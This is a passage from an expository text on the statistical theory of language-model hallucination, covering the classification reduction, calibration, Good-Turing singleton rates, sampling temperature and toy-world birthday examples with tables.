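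A model's probabilities can catch more of its errors than one would expect from its misclassification rate. The spreading model's classifier fails on 22.6% of the mix, but only by rejecting right dates, so everything it accepts is true. Replacing every rejected answer with "I don't know" would therefore remove all the errors, along with the one guess in 365 that would have been right. The result would be the abstaining model, which has a large δ.

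Real models do not separate correct answers from errors so cleanly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) presents a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut its error rate to 5% also discards 52% of its correct answers. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right, but the confidence score does not show which ones are wrong.

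The reduction also works in only one direction, because a good classifier does not guarantee a good generator. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for a classifier that scores a response by comparing its probability under a trained model with its probability under an earlier version of that model. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves the wrong answers no more likely than before. The comparison then sorts right from wrong perfectly, but the model still almost never writes the right answer. The paper's example is Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find.

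Some tasks seem to contradict the claim that generating is at least as hard as classifying. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two networks that are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of points turns one into the other. Producing such a pair is trivial, since two networks with different numbers of links will do. But nobody knows a fast method that can decide the question for every pair. (The paper calls the decision NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved.)

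This example does not contradict the theorem, for two reasons. First, most pairs of networks are not isomorphic, so valid answers far outnumber errors and the bound is vacuous. Second, a program that always uses the trick about links produces only easy pairs, so it would not match a training distribution that also contained hard ones. "At least as hard" applies to generating the whole range of valid text in roughly the right proportions, not to generating only easy cases.

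Research on language generation in the limit reaches similar results for separate checkers. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a detector given only valid strings has a task as hard as identifying the target language in Gold's game, which is usually impossible. A detector also given labelled invalid strings can always succeed eventually. Gold's procedure, which Kalavasis and colleagues describe, shows why the labels help. It always picks the first candidate language that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target eventually conflicts with some label, so the procedure reaches the target after finitely many changes. This can take a long time, and in the toy world the detector would still need evidence about each of the 5,000,010 people.

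### Random errors and near misses

The errors in the Is-It-Valid mix are drawn at random from E, but the falsehoods people meet in practice are often mostly true. A typical example is a biography with one wrong date. A random member of E would get nearly everything wrong, so it is much easier to recognise as false.

This difference can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose each question asks for the birthdays of two people, chosen independently, and a response is valid only if both dates are right. Each question then has 365² − 1 = 133,224 wrong answers. The spreading model gives at least one wrong date in 70% of its answers, but the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least 21%.

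The guarantee is low because of questions about one seen and one unseen person. The model gives the right date for the first and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the second. Each of these 365 answers has a probability of 1/365, far above the new threshold of 1/133,224, so the classifier accepts all of them, although 364 are wrong. Random errors seldom include a right date, so these 364 make up only 0.3% of the errors in the mix for that question and add little to the misclassification rate. The gap is wider with three people per question, where the model errs in 83% of answers and the bound is about 9%.

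The third class, which Kalai and colleagues allow for gibberish, can be used to raise the bound. Its texts count as errors when the model generates them but do not appear in the mix, and the proof does not require them to be nonsense. We can therefore put the answers with two wrong dates into the third class and leave only the 728 answers with exactly one wrong date in E. The threshold rises to 1/728, and the 364 wrong answers that the classifier accepts are now half of E. The bound rises from 21% to 45%, which is still below the actual 70%. The increase shows that the choice of random errors depends partly on how we set up the problem.

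The theorem holds for err_iiv, the misclassification rate on the theorem's own Is-It-Valid mix. A test made of popular misconceptions would be harder than this mix, so a model's failure rate on such a test cannot simply replace err_iiv in the formula.

The bound is also uninformative unless true answers are far fewer than false ones. If the prompt is "Give an odd number", half of the plausible answers are valid, so the middle term is about 1 and a classifier no worse than a coin toss gives a bound of zero or less. The bound can still be informative for open-ended prompts with a huge number of good responses. Each true biography, for example, has many false variants, so the ratio of true to false answers may still be tiny. But the middle term combines the largest V_c with the smallest E_c over all prompts. A single yes/no question among millions of others makes min|E_c| equal to 1, which makes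 the bound uninformative for the whole collection. Since the theorem holds for any distribution of prompts, applying it to each type of question separately avoids this problem.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination for open-ended prompts, which the theorem does not do. The theorem therefore supports a weaker conclusion for biographies and essays than for single factual questions.

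For questions with few options, they prove a variant without the ratio or the calibration term. It requires exactly one acceptable response to each question, so abstaining is not allowed. If every question has at least C options, then for some threshold between 0 and 1

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · err_iiv

The proof uses a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts an option to which the model gives a probability of 0.3 in 30% of draws. Averaged over thresholds, the classifier rejects the right answer exactly as often as the model fails to give it, which contributes err/2 to the misclassification rate. It accepts each wrong answer as often as the model gives it, which contributes at most err/(2(C − 1)). Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, so adding the two contributions and rearranging gives the inequality.

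If the question is whether a stranger's birthday falls in the first or second half of the year, C is 2 and the factor in front of err_iiv is 1. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to each half has a misclassification rate of 1/2 at every threshold. The variant therefore gives a lower bound of 1/2 on the error rate, which equals the model's actual rate, while the main theorem gives no positive lower bound.

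### From causes of misclassification to causes of hallucination

The reduction shows that a high misclassification rate implies a high error rate in generation, but it does not show that the misclassification rate is high. Haupt (2025) makes this point in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides from a meeting at Stanford. He agrees that Kalai and colleagues make a good case that δ and |V|/|E| are small, but is less sure how convincing their case is that classification is hard. For birthdays they prove it, since no classifier can do better than a coin toss on people missing from the data. For most other kinds of text, someone would have to measure the misclassification rate or find a specific reason for it to be high.

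Learning theory supplies several such reasons, one of which is that a rule may be too complicated to learn from the available examples. Researchers measure this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The higher it is, the more labelled examples a learner needs in the worst case. Horokh and Rizzo contrast the rules of grammar, which have a short description and a low VC dimension, with birthdays. The statement "this person was born on 1 January" could be true of any combination of the 5,000,010 people in the toy world, so the VC dimension is at least 5,000,010. A million training statements, half of them about the same ten people, are far too few.

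Limits on computation can also cause errors. In an example from the preprint, the training data consist of encrypted messages, each with its correct decryption, and the model must decrypt new ones without knowing the key. If the encryption is secure, no practical program can tell a matching pair from a mismatched one much better than by guessing. Suppose there are a million possible messages and the model's classifier has a misclassification rate above 49.5%. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 0.99 − 2/999,999 − δ, so a calibrated model gets about 99% of its decryptions wrong. Unlike a stranger's birthday, each answer here is determined by the data and the key, but finding it would take the model too much computation.

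Misclassification can also occur because the type of model suits the task poorly, so errors can arise even on facts that appear often in the data. Vempala presents this range of causes as the point of the theorem, because it lets researchers trace hallucinations to the causes of misclassification, which they understand much better. Kalai and Vempala's earlier result covered only arbitrary facts.

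Whether a cause of classification errors also causes generation errors depends on which classifiers it affects. When information is missing or text is securely encrypted, every classifier without the answer or the key makes errors, so every calibrated language model without them does too. A weakness in one classifier design leads to generation errors only if the language model's probabilities share it. For example, a small program that cannot add will misclassify sums, but that is no reason to expect errors from a language model that has learned addition.

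## Calibration: the premise that forces the errors

The theorem that relates generation to classification subtracts δ, the miscalibration, from its lower bound on the error rate. A model with a large δ can therefore avoid errors, as the abstaining model does. To conclude that base models hallucinate, we need a reason to think that pretraining keeps δ small.

### From weather forecasts to generated text

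In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid described calibration with the example of a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. Kalai and colleagues distinguish three possible requirements for her forecasts. The weakest is that her average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. A stricter one is that the two also match on the days when her forecast is above some threshold, such as 50%. Dawid's own requirement is that they match at every forecast level, so that it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts 30%. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets all three requirements, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

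δ carries the requirement with a threshold over to language models. It is the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to A, the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing how many training texts and how many generated texts lie above the threshold. The comparison should use fresh texts from the same source instead of texts the model trained on. If the reciting model has stored a million birthday statements, all of its training texts and outputs lie above the threshold, so the measured gap is zero. Only 54.8% of fresh statements lie above it, so the true δ is 0.452. The auditor also needs to know |E|, which is easy to determine for birthdays and very hard for most other text.

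Kalai and Vempala had earlier used a definition closer to Dawid's own requirement. Put all statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group B, and replace p(y) for each statement y in the group by the group's average, p̄(y) = p(B)/|B|. The model is calibrated if p̂ = p̄. Otherwise its miscalibration is

Mis = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − p̂(y)|

summed over all statements y. This is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set. Because a real model seldom gives two statements exactly the same probability, Kalai and Vempala also define a version with a fixed number of bins. Each bin holds statements of similar probability and receives about the same share of the model's output.

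In the toy world, statements fall into four groups under the spreading model: the right dates of famous people, the right dates of obscure people in the training data, all 365 dates for each unseen person, and the wrong dates for everyone in the training data. In each group the model's probability equals the average of p, so its miscalibration is zero even though 45.1% of its statements are false.

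With one group for each probability, Mis is never smaller than δ, because A consists of whole groups, but it can be much larger. Suppose the model swapped the shares of the people in its data, so that famous people received 4.8% of its statements instead of 50%, and the obscure people it had seen received 50% instead of 4.8%. All these statements would still lie above the threshold, so δ would stay at zero, but Mis would be 0.45. The theorem with δ therefore requires less of a model than the 2024 theorem did.

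Good and bad models alike can have zero miscalibration under both definitions. A uniform distribution over all texts does, though it requires no knowledge of the language, and in the toy world it errs 99.7% of the time. The model that picks uniformly from the valid texts also has zero miscalibration, and it never errs. Calibration forces errors only in combination with misclassification. The uniform model's classifier rejects every text, so its misclassification rate is 1/2 and, by the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

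### Facts and tokens

Researchers had usually measured the calibration of language models one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala consider this the wrong level for studying hallucination, and trigram models show why. A trigram model takes its probabilities from counts of which word followed each pair of words, so when it gives "paper" a 5% chance, "paper" comes next about 5% of the time. The model is calibrated on tokens almost by construction, yet it can write nonsense such as "the mayor of the soup was cold and rainy days in the morning paper", in which any three neighbouring words are unremarkable.

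Token probabilities also depend on wording. "Mara Quill's birthday is 9 May" and "Mara Quill was born on the ninth of May" state the same fact, and a model may divide its probability between them in any proportion. Kalai and Vempala therefore define p̂(y) as the total probability of all texts that state the fact y. But a fact has exponentially many wordings, so for many models nobody can compute this total. They suggest testing the theory on synthetic data in which every fact has one standard wording, as in the toy world.

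### Why pretraining should make δ small

Kalai and colleagues justify a small δ with a short calculation. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and divide all probabilities by their new total so that they again sum to one. The cross-entropy of the adjusted model is

L(p̂ₛ) = L(p̂) − p(A) ln s + ln(s · p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

The second term is the decrease in loss from making the texts in A more likely, and the last is the increase from dividing by the new total. The derivative with respect to s at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a minimum.

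The model from the earlier comparison that put 99.9% of its probability on "I don't know" has a loss of 12.8 when a text gives the birthday of an unseen person. The abstention lies above the threshold and the dates lie below it, so reducing s shifts probability to the dates and lowers the loss. At s = 1/1000, the model abstains about half the time and its loss is 6.6. As s approaches zero, the loss approaches 5.9 and the model approaches the spreading model. The adjustment improves the model's predictions but raises its error rate on unseen people from 0.1% to 99.7%.

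At the best value of s, the adjusted model gives A exactly the probability p(A), and its loss is at least 2δ² lower than the original model's. Adjusting a model with a δ of 0.45 can therefore lower the loss by at least 0.4 per text, but with a δ of 0.1 the reduction may be only 0.02. The loss on a page of text runs to hundreds, so removing the last few points of miscalibration would barely improve it. The argument makes a large δ implausible but doesn't rule out a modest one.

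It also assumes that the model can make the adjustment. In their Methods section, Kalai and colleagues limit the conclusion to models powerful enough to approximate the rescaling. They are less careful in the main text, where they cite earlier work as having shown that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration. That work, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), rejects the claim in this general form.

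The paper's counterexample is logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome by fitting an S-shaped curve. Half of the data points are "no", spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the chance of "yes" is exactly 50%. But the curve with the lowest loss rises through this stretch, so it is miscalibrated, predicting less than 50% on the left and more than 50% on the right. A flat curve at 50% belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

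Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for yes/no predictions, a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much. A deep neural network can represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers, but logistic regression cannot. Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that a well-trained network has already made any improvement this simple, and call this a heuristic belief.

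The relevant loss is the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this distinction to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Developers trained those networks on small datasets until the networks fitted every example, which drove the training loss far below the loss on new images. The reciting model is the extreme case of such overfitting. Large language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss nearly equals their loss on new text.

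### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in research on language models. In the theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate, it is a property of the text a model generates, compared with the text people write. In most other research it is a property of confidence, and a model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the common view that well-calibrated models hallucinate less, which uses the second meaning.

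A model can have the second property without the first. Suppose the abstaining model, when asked how likely it is that Mara Quill was born on 9 May, gives a probability of 1/365, and does equally well for every other unseen person and date. Its confidence is perfectly accurate. But when asked for her birthday, it answers "I don't know", an answer that never appears in the training statements, so its δ is 0.452. Kalai and colleagues write that models after post-training "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This is sensible advice about generated text, but it would be bad advice about confidence, because accurate confidence allows a model to abstain in the right places.

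The "1 January" model has nearly the same δ as the abstaining model, so a large δ is not a sign of success either. Telling them apart requires checking whether the model has moved its probability to abstentions or concentrated it on one guess.

### Measurements on base models

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its histograms compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. The base model was well calibrated, and the later model was noticeably less so. Kalai and Vempala reprint the histograms as consistent with their theory that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, though they caution that a multiple-choice test does not measure generative calibration. Kalai and colleagues also have a bound without δ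 only for pure multiple choice, so their argument depends least on calibration in the setting that the histograms test.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration on open-ended questions. They asked a model each question 50 times, sampling from its own probabilities, and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and checked whether it matched the share of questions on which that answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using two sets each of mathematics problems and factual questions.

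Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. This was true of the smallest models and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. More accurate models were not better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result with a broader version of the rescaling argument. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by making its top answer less likely on those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated on any given grouping of texts exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Without prompts, calibration on the two groups "above the threshold" and "below the threshold" gives δ = 0.

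Making an answer less likely is harder for a model that writes one word at a time, because it has to change the probability of the first word before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjustment is simple if the network can already compute, at each point, how likely its text is to end in its most likely answer. They do not prove that pretraining finds such adjustments, but the idea can be tested, because it implies that calibration should fail when a model cannot predict its own answer, for example when it reasons through several steps first.

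Base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On one set of school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 sampled answers. In a separate test on base models of five sizes, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

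Post-training often left models miscalibrated too. Of three versions of one model, the base version and one further trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third also underwent Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely, and it was much less well calibrated. Imitation training uses cross-entropy, as pretraining does, but Direct Preference Optimization does not. Most models that were miscalibrated after post-training were overconfident, so they resembled the "1 January" model more than the abstaining one. This weakens the reading of the GPT-4 histograms as a trade of calibration for fewer hallucinations, because a model can lose calibration and still guess.

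Other work mostly assumes that base models are calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes using a base model's confidence to correct the overconfidence of its post-trained version. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach for questions on which the two models disagree. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that its correction works better for larger models and attributes this to larger base models being better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find that calibration improves with size. They note that earlier studies that did find this measured next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so the disagreement may come from the measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the loss of calibration after post-training to the chat format, citing a finding that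 post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

None of these studies measured δ. The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues come closest, since a base model that answered "1 January" for every stranger would have failed their test. But five worked examples with answers preceded every question, which made the models unlikely to write "I don't know". The experiments are therefore good evidence that base models spread their guesses when they have to answer, but much weaker evidence of how often they would abstain without such examples, which also affects δ. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect calibration to fail on questions unlike the training text, such as those in a test built from common misconceptions.

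### Sampling and the likeliest answer

The discussion so far concerns text sampled directly from the model's own probabilities, or at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. This shifts probability toward the more likely outputs, and as T approaches zero, the model always produces the most likely one. The theorem still holds, but err and δ then describe the adjusted distribution, which pretraining did not fit to the data.

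Kalai and colleagues allow for training data in which some responses are abstentions. Suppose "I don't know" is the response to half of all birthday questions in the training dialogues, whoever the person is. A calibrated model then gives "I don't know" a probability of 1/2 for an unseen person and each date a probability of 1/730. Sampling at temperature 1 produces a wrong date about half the time. If the temperature applies to whole responses, the error rate falls to 19% at T = 0.8 and 0.3% at T = 0.5. If the model always picks the most likely response, it answers "I don't know" to every such question.

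The data need far fewer abstentions than this. "I don't know" is the most likely response about an unseen person whenever the abstention rate is above 1 in 366. As long as the rate is below one half, the most likely response about a person in the data is still the right date. With an abstention rate of 40% and a million training dialogues, sampling in the toy world gives an error rate of 28%. Choosing the most likely response instead removes every error and still answers correctly for everyone whose birthday is in the data, but δ rises from zero to 0.49. This works because the calibrated model's probabilities already separate the people in the data from the rest, which sampling at temperature 1 doesn't fully exploit.

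In practice, software applies the temperature to one word at a time. At temperature zero, it picks the most likely next word at each step. This can give a very different result from picking the most likely whole response. Suppose again that 40% of responses are "I don't know" and the other 60% all begin "Her birthday is". The most likely first word is "Her", and the model then has to finish with a date. For an unseen person, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is worse than sampling. The popular explanation, that a model starts a sentence it cannot truthfully finish, is correct in this case. The exact equivalence between predicting words and predicting whole texts holds for sampling at temperature 1, but not when software picks the most likely word at each step.

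Choosing the most likely answer also helps with facts that a model has partly learned. If a calibrated model's most likely answer to each of a set of questions has a probability of 70%, always giving that answer will be wrong 30% of the time. Sampling will be wrong between 42% and 51% of the time, depending on how the remaining 30% is divided among other answers, because it often picks a less likely answer when the most likely one is right.

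Lowering the temperature doesn't help with unseen people if the data contains no abstentions. Kalai and Vempala remark that if the training text has no retractions in which the writer admits to having no idea, a generated sentence is unlikely to end with one. In the original toy world nobody ever writes "I don't know", so the most likely response about an unseen person is some date. If 1 January is slightly more common than the other dates, always choosing the most likely response turns the spreading model into the "1 January" model.

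## Rare facts: how often a fact appears and how often a model gets it wrong

A calibrated base model mentions people missing from its training data roughly as often as new human-written text does. Nearly all the birthdays it gives for those people are false, so its error rate depends on the share of new text that concerns facts missing from the data. In the toy world, this share follows from known probabilities. The probabilities for real text are unknown, but counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of the share.

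### Estimating what is missing

The missing mass of a sample is the probability that the next draw from the same distribution is something absent from the sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives the example of drawing b, c, b from the letters a, b, c and d. The missing mass is then p(a) + p(d). The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the number of draws. Only c appears once here, so the estimate is 1/3. If the four letters are equally likely, the true value is 1/2, and three draws are too few to estimate it well.

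The method works because each item in a sample of N can be treated as the latest draw and checked against the other N − 1. The item is new if and only if it appears once in the full sample. Checking all N items this way estimates how often a draw is new, and the estimate is the share of items that appear once.

An item with probability p is absent from all N draws with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so it adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The estimate divides the number of items seen once by N, so this item adds p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ to its expected value. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare item. For a common item, both contributions are close to zero. Summing over all items shows that the estimate is too high on average, but by no more than 1/N, whatever the distribution and however many kinds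 of item there are.

A single sample can still be unrepresentative. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large N the estimator's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/N for any distribution, so its typical error is at most about 0.79/√N, or 0.0008 with a million draws. They also prove that no other estimator can bring the worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/N, so a better method could lower the constant, but its worst-case error would still shrink no faster than 1/√N.

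These figures refer to the absolute error. As *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains, no estimator is reliable in relative terms for every distribution. If the toy world's training data contained 200 million birthday statements, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one obscure person was still missing. If one were, the missing mass would be one in ten million, while the estimate would most likely be zero. A lower bound on hallucination needs only a small absolute error, so this large relative error doesn't affect it.

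### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to questions and answers. They call a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Examples in which the response is "I don't know" count towards N but not as answers.

With a million statements in the toy world, each obscure person appears 0.1 times on average. The expected number who appear exactly once is 5,000,000 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 452,419. Famous people each appear many times, so the singleton rate is 0.452. The true missing mass is also 0.452, because about 4,524,000 obscure people never appear and each accounts for one statement in ten million. The typical gap between the two in a sample like this is only about 0.0005, according to a formula that Rajaraman and colleagues derive.

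The theorem uses the share of statements that are about people who appear only once, which is 45% in these data. This is easy to confuse with the share of people who appear only once, which is 95% of about 475,800 different people. Kalai and colleagues illustrate their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A reader who took "20% of birthday facts" to mean 20% of the different facts would predict an error rate of 95% in the toy world, more than twice the actual rate.

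In the toy world, the spreading model gives the right date for all 452,419 singletons, and its errors all concern people who never appear in the training data. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing.

With ten times as much data, there are about 1,839,000 singletons, four times as many as before. But there are now ten million statements, so the singleton rate and the missing mass both fall to 0.184.

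Abstentions in the data also lower the singleton rate. If 40% of the million training responses are "I don't know", regardless of whom the question is about, the singleton rate is 0.283 instead of 0.452. A calibrated model then errs less often because it abstains on 40% of the questions it cannot answer. It does not know more birthdays, because the share of questions about people whose birthday is missing from the data rises slightly, from 45% to 47%.

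### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this kind. Their monofact estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents n. With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact estimate − Mis − 300 · |F|/|H| − 7/√n

Here Mis is the 2024 paper's measure of miscalibration, F is the set of true statements and H is the set of false ones. The bound needs the sparsity and regularity assumptions. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same expected probability of appearing in new text.

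The proof starts with the missing mass, p(U), and makes deductions for three reasons the model's rate of falsehoods could be lower. First, a miscalibrated model may write unseen statements too rarely. Second, even a calibrated model may do so slightly, if it gives some unseen statements the same probability as some seen statements that are more common in p. Third, some of the unseen statements the model writes will be true. On average, the second and third deductions total at most 2|F|/|H|. Markov's inequality gives a bound on this total that holds with 99% confidence and is 150 times as large. Finally, the proof replaces p(U) with the monofact estimate and subtracts at most 7/√n for the estimation error.

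The factor of 300 has little effect for citations or lunches, where false statements vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays the ratio is only 364 to 1, so the sparsity term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is negative. At 90% confidence the factor falls to 30 and the bound in the toy world is about 0.36, after a small allowance for birthdays not being perfectly regular. Birthdays are therefore a poor example for the 2024 theorem, although they are the standard example for its successor.

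### The theorem for arbitrary facts

The later theorem, which appeared in the 2025 preprint and again in *Nature*, replaces regularity with a more specific model of arbitrary facts. Each question c has a set of possible answers, and chance picks one of them as correct, with equal probabilities and independently of every other question. In the training data, people respond to c either with the correct answer or with "I don't know", at a rate that may differ from question to question. Kalai and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns a model from N such examples satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

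err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. "Any algorithm" covers every architecture and every amount of computing power. Independence is what removes the factor of 300. The 2024 assumptions allow facts to depend on one another, so a single lucky guess could make a model right about many of them at once. If the answers are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel.

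The proof starts from the reduction theorem. Each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and the abstention, so the reduction gives

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − 2/min|E_c| − δ

We still have to show that twice the misclassification rate is at least about as large as the singleton rate. The central step in Kalai and colleagues' proof is to treat birthdays missing from the training data as if they were chosen after training. Suppose we choose each person's birthday by spinning a wheel with 365 dates. If the training data do not give Mara Quill's birthday, nothing in training depends on where her wheel stops, so spinning it after training does not change any probabilities.

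By then the model and its classifier are fixed. Like the separate checker with the same training data, the classifier is wrong about her half the time on average, whatever share of the 365 dates it accepts and however large the model is.

The same holds for everyone whose birthday is missing, so on average the misclassification rate is at least half the missing mass. A classifier might do better by luck, but each person's birthday is drawn independently, so over 4.5 million people the luck almost cancels out. This depends on no handful of people making up most of the missing mass. Anyone who accounts for more than about 20 in every million statements is almost certain to appear in a sample of a million, so the people still missing are each mentioned rarely. The Good-Turing estimate then replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate, which anyone with the data can count.

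In the toy world with a million statements, the terms are 0.452 for the singleton rate, 2/364 = 0.005 for the number of wrong dates, and (35 + 82.9)/1,000 = 0.118 for the sampling correction. A calibrated model therefore errs at least 32.9% of the time. Most of the correction arises because the proof combines separate terms for luck and for the error of the Good-Turing estimate into one simpler but larger term. Keeping them separate reduces the correction to 0.039 and raises the bound to 40.8%.

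### A model that reaches the bound

Could a better proof show that calibrated models must err much more often than the singleton rate? Kalai and colleagues rule this out with an algorithm that memorises and guesses. If the training data answer a question, the algorithm copies the answer. Otherwise it spreads its probability evenly over all the possible answers. In both cases it abstains exactly as often as people do on that question, a rate that the theorem treats as known. The resulting model is calibrated at every threshold, and with probability at least 99% it satisfies

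err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

In the toy world, this algorithm produces the spreading model. For a million statements, the upper bound on the model's error rate is 0.452 − 0.001 + 0.013 = 0.464, and its actual error rate is 0.451.

The table gives both bounds for four sizes of training set, with δ = 0. The correction is the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N.

| Training statements | Singleton rate | Correction | Lower bound | Actual error rate | Upper bound |
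|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 2.42 | −1.92 | 0.499 | 0.910 |
| 1 million | 0.452 | 0.118 | 0.329 | 0.451 | 0.464 |
| 10 million | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0 | 0.0004 |

With 1,000 statements, the correction exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the model is wrong half the time. The bound becomes positive at about 40,000 statements. At a billion, the correction is only 0.005, but every obscure person has appeared by then, so there are no unseen facts for the model to get wrong.

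The upper bound applies only to this algorithm. It shows that a model can be calibrated without erring more often than the singleton rate. A real network may still do worse, for instance because it fails to retain a fact that appeared once in its training data.

Kalai and Vempala gave an earlier, cruder algorithm with the same purpose. It divides all statements into those that appear in the data and those that do not, gives the second group a total probability equal to the monofact estimate, and spreads the probability evenly within each group. Its miscalibration is close to zero and its hallucination rate is at most the monofact estimate, but they concede that it is not a good language model. In the toy world, it would mention a famous person no more often than an obscure one who appears in the data, so the ten famous people together would get about one statement in 87,000 instead of half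 of all statements.

### More data and long tails

In the toy world, more data eventually removes every error, because the obscure people are finite in number and equally likely to come up. The missing mass is ½ · e^(−N/10,000,000), which falls exponentially once N passes ten million. Most real quantities, such as word frequencies or city populations, are distributed much less evenly, with a few very common items and a long tail of steadily rarer ones.

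Kalai and Vempala describe a family of such worlds in which the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵏ. If k is 0, all facts are equally common. If k is 1, the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common fact is half as common as the first and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. In the next table, the ten famous people still account for half of the statements, and only the way the obscure people share the other half varies. In one column, 5,000,000 obscure people share it equally, and in another they share it according to Zipf's law. In the last, k is 1.25 and there are infinitely many obscure people.

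| Training statements | Missing mass, equal shares | Missing mass, Zipf's law | Missing mass, endless tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.452 | 0.141 | 0.039 |
| 10 million | 0.184 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| 100 million | 0.00002 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

Unequal shares lower the missing mass at first, because a million statements are enough to cover the better known of the obscure people, who account for much of what people write. But the rarest people take far longer to appear. For the same population and 100 million statements, the missing mass is about 600 times as large under Zipf's law as with equal shares. In the endless tail, the missing mass is proportional to N^(−0.2), so ten times as much data lowers it by only 37%, and halving it takes 32 times as much data.

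For infinite power-law tails, the Good-Turing estimate is also accurate in relative terms. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) proves that, for these tails, its relative error shrinks about as fast as any estimator's can. The singleton rate could therefore track a slowly falling error rate as the training set keeps growing.

Kalai and Vempala remark that in power-law data a constant fraction of entities often appear exactly once, even as datasets grow. The hallucination rate can still fall, because this is a fraction of the distinct entities, which is again the wrong denominator. In the endless tail, 80% of the people in the data appear exactly once at every dataset size in the table, while the singleton rate falls from 0.039 to 0.010.

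In the last column, with a billion statements and an endless tail, the memorise-and-guess model still gets about 1% of birthdays wrong, but the theorem's lower bound is slightly negative and therefore useless. The bound subtracts 2/364, which doesn't shrink as the data grow, so for birthdays it can't be positive when the singleton rate is below about half a per cent, however large the training set. The subtracted term is too small to matter for facts with millions of possible answers.

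### Capitals, birthdays and obituaries

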